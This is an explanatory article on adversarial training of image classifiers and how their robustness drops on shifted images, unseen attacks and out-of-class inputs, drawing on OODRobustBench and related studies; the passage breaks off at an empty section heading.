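# Why adversarially trained models lose robustness on out-of-distribution inputs, and how detectors try to close the gap

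## Adversarial training and the three kinds of out-of-distribution input

Adversarial training makes a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, resistant to small changes that an attacker makes to its inputs. During training, an algorithm searches for the most damaging small change to each example, and the network learns to give the correct label despite it. The protection weakens when the kind of image, the kind of object shown or the method of attack differs from those used in training. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), in contrast to in-distribution (ID) inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training data. Other researchers build detectors, which refuse to classify inputs that look too unlike the training data. The two areas of research overlap because a system in public use can receive inputs that are unfamiliar, hostile or both.

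Much of the work uses the CIFAR-10 dataset. It contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing an airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. For example, a classifier that correctly labelled a photograph of a frog may label it "truck" after changes too faint for a person to notice. Any wrong label will do in an untargeted attack, while in a targeted attack the attacker picks the label in advance.

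To make "slightly" precise, researchers treat the image as a list of numbers and the attacker's change as another list, δ, which is added to it. They measure the size of δ with a norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest entry of δ, ignoring signs. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or ordinary length. If an attacker changes three pixel values by +3, −4 and 0, the l-infinity norm of the change is 4 and its l2 norm is 5. The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest norm δ may have, and the images within that budget form a "ball" around the original.

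The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker can make. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and a common l-infinity budget is 8 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker can move all 3,072 numbers by the full 8 steps and stay within this budget, but the change has an l2 norm of about 1.74, which exceeds an l2 budget of 0.5. Within that l2 budget, the attacker can instead move a single number by half of the entire scale, which exceeds the l-infinity budget. Neither ball contains the other, so resistance to attacks inside one implies little about resistance to attacks inside the other.

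Both balls also approximate a set that is harder to define, the changes that leave a picture looking the same to a person. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left barely alters its appearance but can put it far outside either ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used l-infinity balls in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and called fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for later research.

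### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to make a loss L small on average. The loss is large when the network gives the true label y a low probability. Mądry and colleagues place an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here D is the distribution of images x and their labels, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, such as the l-infinity ball of radius ε. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation in S that most increases the loss on a given image. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

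No formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network, so an algorithm has to search for it. The standard choice is projected gradient descent (PGD). It begins at a random point in the ball and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps this direction and discards the gradient's size, α is the step length, and Π pulls the result back into the ball if the step leaves it.

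For example, three pixels might start at 100, 150 and 200, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used to train on CIFAR-10. After a few updates, their values might be 107, 143 and 199, with gradients of 0.9, −0.02 and 0.3. The next step moves each pixel by 2 in the direction of its gradient's sign, to 109, 141 and 201. The second pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is 45 times smaller. The first two values are now 9 away from their originals, one more than the budget allows, so the projection moves them back to 108 and 142. The next update starts from 108, 142 and 201.

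Mądry and colleagues ran seven such updates per image. Seven steps of size 2 could move a pixel value 14 away from its start, so the projection is needed. The trainer then computes the loss on the altered image, with the original label, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. By Danskin's theorem, this adjustment lowers the worst-case loss if the search has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, so the justification for the procedure is that it works in practice.

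If the loss were small for every perturbation in S, no attack within S could succeed. PGD cannot prove this, because it can fail to find a harmful perturbation that exists. Even a perfect solution would cover only images from D and perturbations from S.

### Three ways to leave the training distribution

An input can fall outside that formula in three ways, and the literature uses "out-of-distribution" for all of them.

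A shifted image shows one of the ten classes under conditions unlike those in the training photographs, such as a ship in fog. The label "ship" is still correct, but the image was not drawn from D. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this dataset shift in *OODRobustBench*, a benchmark for robustness on unfamiliar inputs. It includes images with fog, blur and noise, as well as CIFAR10.1, a newly collected set of photographs of the same ten classes.

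An unseen attack starts from an ordinary image but perturbs it in a way that falls outside S. For example, if the trainer used an l-infinity budget of 8/255, an attacker who changes pixels in a normal test photograph of a frog by up to 12/255 is using an unseen attack. An attack is also unseen if it uses the l2 norm, or if it displaces the pixels slightly rather than changing their brightness, as StAdv does. Li and colleagues call this threat shift.

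An out-of-class image shows none of the ten classes. For CIFAR-10, *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a handwritten 3 from the MNIST dataset. House numbers from the SVHN dataset are another common choice. The min-max formula is undefined for such an image because the loss requires a true label y, and the image has none.

The term "OOD adversarial example" therefore needs to be defined each time it is used. Sehwag and colleagues use it for an out-of-class image that an attacker has perturbed until the classifier assigns it to a chosen class, but it could also describe a frog image perturbed beyond the limit used in training. An attacker can also combine the cases, for example by perturbing the foggy ship image by up to 12/255.

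*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the set of labels stays the same, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. It counts adversarial perturbations as covariate shift, along with changes of style and setting. Under these definitions, the foggy ship and the over-perturbed frog are examples of covariate shift, while the handwritten digit is an example of semantic shift.

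### What the system should do

The right response to an input depends on whether it has a correct label. The ship in fog and the attacked frog each have one, so the best outcome is that label. Abstaining is an acceptable second best, and a wrong label is a failure. The digit has no correct label among the ten, so the only right response is to reject it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors, describes the ideal as robustness to covariate shift together with detection of semantic shift. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) likewise counts shifted images of known classes as in-distribution, so a detector that rejects the foggy ship has made a mistake.

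How serious it is to reject an input like the foggy ship depends on the application. Yang and colleagues accept that in high-risk uses such as medical image classification, and in privacy-sensitive ones, a cautious operator may want predictions only on inputs that closely match the training data, so the rejection is intended. The harm also depends on what happens next. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists rejecting the input, asking a human to verify it and adapting to the new data as possible responses. Sending an image to a radiologist takes a few minutes of work, but leaving a moving car without an answer is more serious.

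The literature is least consistent about how to treat attacked images of known classes. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a detector meant to flag both out-of-class and adversarial images, so refusing the attacked frog counts as a success. *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) of work that joins the two problems, describes a different goal for robust OOD detection. The detector should pass all images of known classes to the classifier and discard all OOD inputs, whether or not they were attacked, so refusing the frog counts as an error. A published detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

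Karunanayake and colleagues also point out that adding a detector gives an attacker two new options. The attacker can perturb the digit so that the detector accepts it, or perturb an ordinary photograph so that the detector rejects it, which can deny service to legitimate users. The attacker can also still try to fool the classifier itself.

### Features and logits

Many detectors work with numbers from inside the classifier. The hidden layers of the network turn the image into a feature vector h(x), and the last of them is the penultimate layer. The final linear layer multiplies that vector by a matrix of weights and adds a bias, giving one score per class:

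$$z = W\,h(x) + b$$

These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 become the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so a standard ten-class network divides all of the probability among its ten classes even when the image is a handwritten digit that belongs to none of them. To reject such an image, the network needs an extra rule or an extra class.

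Papers disagree on what "penultimate layer" means. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses it for the final hidden layer and calls the output of the linear layer that follows the logits, as above. Lee and colleagues use the term in the same way, but Sehwag and colleagues call the logits the outputs of the penultimate layer. The difference depends on whether softmax counts as a layer. *Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection* (2019) counts it as one, which makes the layer that outputs the logits second to last. The length of the vector shows which meaning a paper intends, because a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten logits, whereas its feature vector usually has several hundred entries. Many different feature vectors produce identical logits, so a detector that uses features can separate images that a detector that uses logits cannot.

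### Measuring the result

Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, is the natural measure for shifted images and unseen attacks because each of these inputs has a correct label. The measured value is an upper bound on the true one, since a stronger attack might have succeeded where the one used failed. When the system can abstain, evaluations must also report its refusal rate, because a system that refuses every input never gives a wrong label.

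Accuracy is not a meaningful measure on out-of-class images, because every label the classifier can assign is wrong. Untargeted attacks are also hard to define, since they aim to cause a wrong label and the unaltered image already receives one. Sehwag and colleagues therefore use only targeted attacks and report the target success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the classifier assigns to the class the attacker chose. As the target, they use either a random class other than the one currently predicted or the class with the lowest probability. The rate can also be computed for attacks on known classes, which allows a comparison, but it is not the complement of robust accuracy. If an attacker tries to get a cat classified as a ship and the classifier answers "dog", the targeted attack has failed but the classifier is still wrong.

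A low target success rate shows only that an attacker cannot steer digits toward a target class, not that the system handles them well. Detection metrics measure whether the system rejects them. A detector gives each input a score, here higher for more unusual inputs, and rejects those above a threshold. It can err by rejecting a legitimate input or accepting an OOD one. The false rejection rate is the share of legitimate inputs rejected. Most evaluations measure it on clean test images, and it may be far higher on foggy ones.

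AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, where a higher score means more unusual. Suppose three ID images score 1, 2 and 4 and two OOD images score 3 and 5. The OOD image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The worst-case AUROC is the value after an attacker has perturbed each OOD image to look as ordinary to the detector as the perturbation budget permits. Running an attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC, and a mathematical proof can give a lower bound.

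FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define it this way, with ID inputs as the "positive" class, and Karunanayake and colleagues do the same. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat OOD inputs as positive, so a false positive is an ID input that the detector rejects. Swapping the classes doesn't change AUROC, but it makes FPR95 the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector rejects 95% of OOD inputs.

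Each of these figures is for one pair of datasets. Paplhám and colleagues note that the best possible detection score is the input's probability density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the ID distribution. The best detector for handwritten digits is therefore generally not the best one for house numbers, and an operator seldom knows which will arrive.

AUROC and FPR95 also don't depend on how common OOD inputs are, although a detector's usefulness does. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warn against plain accuracy because, if one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that never rejects anything is right 99% of the time. Given 10,000 inputs at that rate, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% rejects 60 of the 100 OOD inputs but also 495 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so roughly eight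 of every nine rejections are mistakes.

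## How much robustness is lost on shifted images and unseen attacks

Images keep their correct labels under distribution shifts and unseen attacks, so the loss of robustness can be measured as a drop in robust accuracy. The baseline is robust accuracy on the ordinary test set under the attack used in training, and the drop is the difference between that and robust accuracy under the new conditions. A model that, under attack, correctly classifies 60% of ordinary photographs but only 40% of foggy ones has lost 20 percentage points.

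Most work on adversarial training reports only the first of the two figures. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up the standard leaderboard, which ranks models by their accuracy on images from the training distribution under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. *OODRobustBench* (Li and colleagues, 2024) supplies the second figure for 706 models, and most of what follows is based on its results.

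### What OODRobustBench tests

Of the 706 models, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Li and colleagues took 187 models from RobustBench and other publications and trained the rest themselves. They left out defences that rely on randomness or run an optimization on each input, because such defences often look strong only until an attacker takes them into account.

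The benchmark tests shifted images and unseen attacks separately. It attacks shifted images with the method and budget used in training, and it applies unseen attacks only to ordinary test images. Neither test covers an unfamiliar attack on a foggy photograph, which a deployed system might well face.

The shifted images come from two sources. The first is four "natural" sets per dataset, which contain other pictures of the same classes. For CIFAR-10 these are two newly collected sets of photographs (CIFAR10.1 and CIFAR10.2), shrunken ImageNet photographs (CINIC) and artistic renditions (CIFAR10-R). The ImageNet sets include ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because a group of ordinary networks got them wrong. The second source is a program that applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the original test images at five levels of severity. The total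 of 23 dataset shifts includes the natural sets for both datasets and the 15 corruptions, so each model is tested on 19 of them.

The score for shifted images is an average of two averages:

$$R_{\text{shifted}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(R_{c} + R_{n}\big)$$

Here R_c is the mean robust accuracy over the 75 corrupted sets, and R_n is the mean over the four natural sets. Each natural set has a weight of one eighth and each corruption, across all its severities, one thirtieth, so the artistic renditions count almost four times as much as fog. The individual scores are more useful to an operator who expects fog but not artistic renditions.

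The other half of the benchmark consists of six unseen attacks, and the score is the unweighted mean of the results on them. Two are norm-bounded attacks with a larger perturbation limit or a different norm. ReColor changes an image's colours, and StAdv displaces its pixels. PPGD and LPA limit the change by LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's features that tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do.

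Each model needs 80 attacked test runs for the shifted images alone. AutoAttack is too slow for this, so Li and colleagues used MM5, which is about 32 times faster. On ordinary test images, MM5's results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average. On shifted images, MM5 gave robust accuracies 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than AutoAttack in a check of ten models. These errors are too small to matter compared with the robustness losses measured using MM5.

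### The average losses

The average model lost much of its robustness in all three groups. The table lists the average losses in percentage points and the budgets for the two norm-bounded unseen attacks.

| Training | Unseen l-infinity budget | Unseen l2 budget | Loss on shifted images | Loss under unseen attacks | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 12/255 | 0.5 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
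| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 8/255 | 1 | 20 | 42 | 31 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 8/255 | 1 | 27 | 22 | 24 |

The loss varies widely between shifts, which the averages don't show. In the first group, robust accuracy fell by 38 points on artistic renditions, 32 under altered contrast and 30 in fog, but by an average of 9 under Gaussian noise.

Losses under unseen attacks are harder to interpret because they can reflect an attack's greater strength as well as its unfamiliarity. An attacker allowed 12/255 can do everything an attacker allowed 8/255 can do and more, so robust accuracy would fall even for a model that generalised perfectly. This partly explains the 42-point loss in the l2 group, whose models trained against changes of length 0.5 and then faced changes of length 1, as well as l-infinity changes whose length can reach 1.74. The loss on shifted images is a cleaner measure of failure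 to generalise because the attack stays the same and only the images change.

### Splitting the loss for one model

Robust accuracy can fall on shifted images for two reasons. The model may misclassify a foggy ship even without an attack, or it may classify the foggy image correctly and fail only under attack. Separating the two is useful because ordinary classifiers also make the first kind of error.

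The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the 2024 results is a WideResNet-70-16, a very large image network, trained with 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model. Li and colleagues list it as BDM. Between ordinary and shifted test images, its clean accuracy falls from 93.2% to 76.0%, and its robust accuracy falls 26.3 points, from 70.7% to 44.4%.

On ordinary images, 70.7 of every 93.2 correct answers survive the attack, or 76%. If the same fraction survived on shifted images, robust accuracy there would be

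$$76.0 \times \frac{70.7}{93.2} \approx 57.7$$

Lower clean accuracy accounts for the first 13.0 points of the loss, from 70.7% to 57.7%. The remaining 13.3 points, from 57.7% to the measured 44.4%, reflect extra fragility under attack. Of the shifted images that the model classifies correctly without an attack, it still classifies only 58% correctly when they are attacked. About half of the loss would therefore remain even if the model recognised unattacked shifted images as well as ordinary ones.

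The split depends somewhat on the order of the calculation. Applying the lower survival rate to the original clean accuracy first attributes 16 points to fragility and 10 to clean accuracy. Neither component is small in either order. The same calculation for the most robust model in each group gives the following figures.

| Most robust model in the 2024 results | Clean accuracy, ordinary → shifted | Robust accuracy, ordinary → shifted | Points lost through clean accuracy | Points lost through extra fragility |
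|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 l-infinity, BDM | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 13 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 l2, BDM | 95.5% → 80.0% | 85.0% → 60.8% | 14 | 10 |
| ImageNet l-infinity, Swin-L | 78.9% → 45.8% | 59.8% → 23.6% | 25 | 11 |

On ImageNet, most of the loss comes from plain misclassification, partly because an eighth of the test's weight goes to a set of photographs chosen for being hard to classify.

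The unseen attacks are tested on ordinary images, where BDM's clean accuracy stays at 93.2%. Its entire drop in robustness, from 70.7% to 35.8%, is therefore due to the attacks.

### Bigger losses for better models

Li and colleagues found that models with higher in-distribution robustness lost more points on shifted images and unseen attacks, which they interpreted as diminishing returns. Averaged over both, BDM lost 30.6 points, while a small, quickly trained network at the bottom of the published CIFAR-10 list started at 43.3% and lost 18.3 points.

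The comparison changes if the loss is measured by division instead of subtraction. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) divides out-of-distribution performance by in-distribution performance. By that measure the two models are almost level, since BDM keeps 57% of its robustness and the small network keeps 58%. BDM keeps more on shifted images (63% against 58%) but less under unseen attacks (51% against 57%). BDM also has the higher absolute score in every column, so the small network's smaller loss is not a reason to prefer it.

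### Predicting the loss from in-distribution robustness

For most shifts, models' robustness on the shifted data is close to a linear function of their in-distribution robustness. The linear fit has an R² above 0.9 for most of the dataset shifts, meaning it accounts for more than 90% of the variation between models. A similar relationship was already known for the clean accuracy of ordinary classifiers, but it did not guarantee one for robustness, because robustness and accuracy tend to trade off against each other and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not predict robustness on shifted images.

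The scores that Li and colleagues list for individual CIFAR-10 l-infinity models imply lines close to these, in percent:

$$R_{\text{shifted}} \approx 0.714\,R_{\text{ID}} - 5.3 \qquad\qquad R_{\text{unseen}} \approx 0.467\,R_{\text{ID}} + 4.8$$

A model that scores ten points higher on the standard leaderboard scores about seven points higher on shifted images and fewer than five points higher against unseen attacks. The gain is much smaller for some individual shifts, such as fog on ImageNet, where the slope between the two scores is roughly 0.1 and ten extra leaderboard points correspond to about one.

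The lines also provide a fairer way to compare models. Adversarial effective robustness is a model's measured robustness out of distribution minus the value that the line predicts from its in-distribution robustness:

$$R'(f) = R_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(R_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

Effective robustness is a model's measured robustness minus the value the fitted line predicts from its in-distribution robustness. BDM is an excellent model, but on shifted images it scores 44.4% where the line predicts 45.2%, so its effective robustness is about −0.8 points. Hypersphere embedding is one of a few training methods that beat the trend. A model trained with it has only 53.8% robustness in-distribution, for which the line predicts 30.0% under unseen attacks. It scored 46.2%, an effective robustness of +16.2 points, and rose from 70th place to third when the ranking included out-of-distribution tests.

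A model can have positive effective robustness and still be the worse choice. One vision transformer in the results has an effective robustness of +1.5 on shifted images, but its robust accuracy there is 29.6%, well below BDM's.

Fitting a line requires labelled images from the new conditions, which an operator may not have. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how often two models gave the same answer to attacked images, which requires no labels. Agreement on ordinary images predicted agreement on CIFAR10.1 (R² of 0.99) and on images with impulse noise (R² of 0.95). Estimating robustness from unlabelled images is therefore plausible, though they tried only these two shifts.

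### Where the prediction fails

The line fits poorly for artistic renditions, noise, fog and contrast changes, and the fit gets worse when weak models are left out. The models that deviate from the line are mostly the strongest published ones, which an operator is likely to pick.

The most extreme case is a model trained with helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which had 60.9% robust accuracy in-distribution and ranked 22nd. Under Gaussian noise, its robust accuracy fell 46 points to about 15%, while the average model lost 9 points. It lost 43 points under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise. Its rank fell to 57th when these results were included.

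HAT may not be the cause, since only this one of the method's four implementations on RobustBench collapsed. Li and colleagues saw a similar failure in every model trained with AutoAugment or IDBH, two schemes for varying the training images, and milder failures in models trained with a particular recipe for transformers. They suspect an image transformation shared by AutoAugment and IDBH but did not isolate a cause. Testing directly with Gaussian noise, one of the simplest shifts to simulate, would have exposed the problem before deployment.

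Results vary more across unseen attacks than across image shifts. Robustness to the training attack predicts robustness to other norm-bounded attacks reasonably well, with R² above 0.7 in every group, and it also predicts robustness to ReColor. But for LPA and StAdv on CIFAR-10 l-infinity models, R² is close to zero. A top-ranked model is therefore no more likely than a mid-ranked one to withstand an attack that displaces pixels, as StAdv does, and further gains on the leaderboard can't be expected to help.

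### The projected ceilings

Li and colleagues also extended each line to a hypothetical model with 100% in-distribution robustness. For CIFAR-10 l-infinity models, this gives about 66% robustness on shifted images (71.4 − 5.3).

| Training | Projected ceiling, shifted images | Projected ceiling, unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 43% | 52% |

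They concluded that refining existing methods is unlikely to produce high robustness out of distribution. This is a sound description of the trend, but the projected figures are not mathematical limits. The projection assumes that the line stays straight for another 29 points beyond the best CIFAR-10 l-infinity model in the data, and for another 40 on ImageNet. It also assumes that future models will resemble present ones, but hypersphere embedding is already 16 points above one of the lines. Where the best models scatter most widely, the line is least reliable at the end where the projection starts.

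In another respect the ceilings are too high, because 100% robustness may be unreachable. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes scaling experiments on CIFAR-10 in which robustness levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people too. At 90%, the lines give 59% robustness on shifted images and 47% under unseen attacks.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

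The measurements above are from models published by 2023, and the in-distribution record has risen only slightly since. In April 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 l-infinity leaderboard with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. This model, presented in 2024, used 300 million synthetic images, six times as many as BDM, which was fifth with 70.69% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which is harder and has 100 classes, the best RobustBench model reached 42.66% robust accuracy.

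*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary classifiers with all 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards. The newest of those 186 models dated from 2024, and the 30 ImageNet models among them averaged 46.69% robust accuracy. Bunzel names a CIFAR-10 model as the most robust, with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench now lists that model at 73.10% because a stronger attack caused it to make more errors.

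All of these scores are in-distribution. If the 2024 trend lines still hold, the current leader would reach about 47% on shifted images and 39% under unseen attacks. Its three-point lead over BDM would shrink to around two points on shifted images, such as those with fog or noise. These are projections, and the HAT result shows that a single model can fall far below its projection.

Newer papers don't necessarily measure robustness to attacks on shifted images. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) combine several specialised networks to reduce the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness to different norms, but their out-of-distribution test measures accuracy on corrupted images that nobody has attacked. For BDM, such a test would have shown the fall in accuracy on unattacked images from 93.2% to 76.0%, but not the larger fall under attack from 70.7% to 44.4%.

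### How strong the shift is

OODRobustBench averages over five severities of each corruption, which can hide a sudden collapse as severity increases. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) studied such collapses with handwritten digits in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*. They added Gaussian noise at ten evenly spaced levels, trained networks on clean digits and the mildest level, and tested them on the other levels.

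A small convolutional network with ordinary training averaged 77.8% at level 4, 47.7% at level 5 and 26.5% at level 6. Larger networks' scores fell too, but at higher levels. Among ResNet-50 networks, ordinary training reached 97.4% at level 4 and a method called spectral decoupling reached 97.8%. At level 6 they reached 54.8% and 76.5%, although individual networks varied a good deal. A test that stopped at level 4 would have missed this gap.

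Training on extreme conditions doesn't reliably prepare a network for mild ones. It worked for noisy digits, but not for CIFAR-10 photographs altered to look as if taken in poor light. Networks trained on clean images and the darkest level did worse on mildly dark photographs, and even on clean ones. Training on a moderate level of darkness avoided the problem.

These experiments involved no attacker and no adversarially trained models, so they give an upper bound on robust accuracy at each severity but don't show how it changes between severities. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same images. A network with 26.5% clean accuracy therefore has at most 26.5% robust accuracy. It seems sensible to report results under attack separately for each severity, and to include severities somewhat beyond what the operator expects.

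### Places the model has never seen

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) used images from different sources instead of simulated shifts such as fog and noise. They trained ResNet-50 networks on several "domains", such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested them on a held-out domain, such as sketches. The attacker had a small l-infinity budget of 2/255 in both training and testing. The table gives their results for networks trained partly on PGD examples and tested with AutoAttack. The last two columns apply the same split as for BDM.

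| Dataset | Clean accuracy, known → new domain | Robust accuracy, known → new domain | Points lost through clean accuracy | Points lost through extra fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 14 | 5 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 14 | 4 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 8 | 4 |
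| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 33 | 16 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images from hospitals) | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% | 3 | 19 |

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains. This is true compared with ordinary training, which left robust accuracy below 1% in every new domain. But the loss of robustness varied widely, from 12 points on VLCS to near-total failure at new wildlife camera sites. Their models were also trained on several domains at once, which should have helped, while most models in OODRobustBench were not.

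A second training method, TRADES, gave higher robustness on both the known and new domains of all five datasets, which agrees with the linear trend. The size of the gain was less predictable. It was smaller in the new domain on three datasets and larger on the other two. On PACS, the gain fell from 3.9 points on the known domains to 1.3 in the new one, while on the hospital images it rose from 2.5 points to 6.5.

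The visual difference between new images and the training images is a poor guide to how much robustness is lost. Alhamoud and colleagues compared the four domains of PACS using FID, a standard statistical distance between sets of images. They measured robustness by certified radius, the size of change to an image within which the model's answer is mathematically guaranteed to stay the same. Photographs were the furthest from the other three domains, yet robustness carried over to them best. When the change was a shift in position, the average radius was even slightly larger than on the training domains. Four domains are too few to establish a general rule, but this result is enough to show that FID is not a safe substitute for testing.

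Clean accuracy can be just as misleading. When networks trained to recognise tumours in tissue from some hospitals were tested on images from another, their clean accuracy fell by less than four points, but their robust accuracy fell by 22, and nearly all of that was extra fragility. Most operators would take the small drop in clean accuracy as evidence that the model had transferred well. They would find the extra fragility only by attacking images from the new hospital.

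## How much is lost on images that belong to none of the classes

Robust accuracy is not defined for out-of-class images, so the main evidence on them comes from target success rates. In a 2019 paper, Sehwag and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of attacks that start from these images. Earlier work had only hinted that such attacks were possible.

### Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers

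Sehwag and colleagues tested 11 networks, each trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each training set, they attacked images from five outside sources: the other two datasets, photographs of objects from VOC12, random photographs from the internet, and Gaussian noise, in which every pixel value is random. They chose images whose labels did not overlap with the model's classes.

The attack used PGD to lower the loss for a target class, rather than to raise the loss for the correct label. The target was usually a random class other than the current prediction. The attack ran for 100 to 1,000 steps, compared with the seven that Mądry and colleagues used in training.

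The main test model was a WideResNet-28-10, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. It had 87.2% clean accuracy. The table gives its target success rates for random targets at three attack budgets.

| Source of the attacked images | Budget 1/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | 1.3% | 22.9% | 65.6% |
| MNIST digits | 1.0% | 5.1% | 11.9% |
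| ImageNet | 3.2% | 44.9% | 83.8% |
| Internet photographs | 3.6% | 46.3% | 83.9% |
| VOC12 | 3.5% | 54.9% | 91.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 11.0% | 87.9% | 100% |

The same architecture with ordinary training had a target success rate of about 100% at budget 8, whether the attack started from CIFAR-10 images or outside images. Adversarial training therefore lowered the rate by about 77 percentage points for CIFAR-10 images, 55 for ImageNet images and only 12 for noise.

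The contrast was sharper for a network adversarially trained on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 brightness scale. Attacks that started from handwritten digits reached a random target class 1.5% of the time, compared with at least 95% for attacks that started from the five outside sources. Outside images are not always easier to attack, though. On an ImageNet model trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken, attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time from ImageNet images and 48.5% of the time from noise.

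Attacks that succeed equally often can also differ in how much they change the image. Feature squeezing is a defence that compares a network's outputs on an image and on simplified copies of it. Attacks on a CIFAR-10 network protected this way always succeeded, whichever source the images came from, but the average change had an l2 norm of 1.24 for CIFAR-10 images and 1.00 for ImageNet images.

Outside the laboratory datasets, Sehwag and colleagues got a commercial content-moderation service to label harmless images as objectionable and a traffic-sign classifier to mistake printed logos and custom signs for traffic signs.

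### A proof that covers only digits

One of the MNIST networks was trained with the convex outer polytope method of Kolter and Wong, which can prove that a network is robust around a given digit. The method computes a region that contains every set of logits the network could produce for images in the ball around that digit. If the correct class has the highest logit everywhere in that region, no attack within the budget can change the prediction. Training adjusts the weights so that this holds for as many digits as possible.

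At a budget of 0.1, attacks reached a random target 0.6% of the time on digits and 72.1% of the time on ImageNet photographs.

The two figures are compatible because each proof covers only the ball around one image, so a proof for a particular 3 doesn't apply to a photograph of a mushroom. An operator could run the same calculation on the photograph, using the network's current prediction in place of a correct label, but it would fail for every photograph whose prediction the attack changed. Even a successful proof would guarantee only that the network keeps giving the same wrong label.

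It seems more accurate to say that the defence's guarantee never covered out-of-class images than to conclude, as Sehwag and colleagues did, that the principle behind the defence is not robust to them. The results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with the same method were 15.1% from CIFAR-10 images and 29.1% from noise, but they don't test its guarantee because the training budget was 2/255 and the attack budget was 8/255.

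### How fair the comparison is

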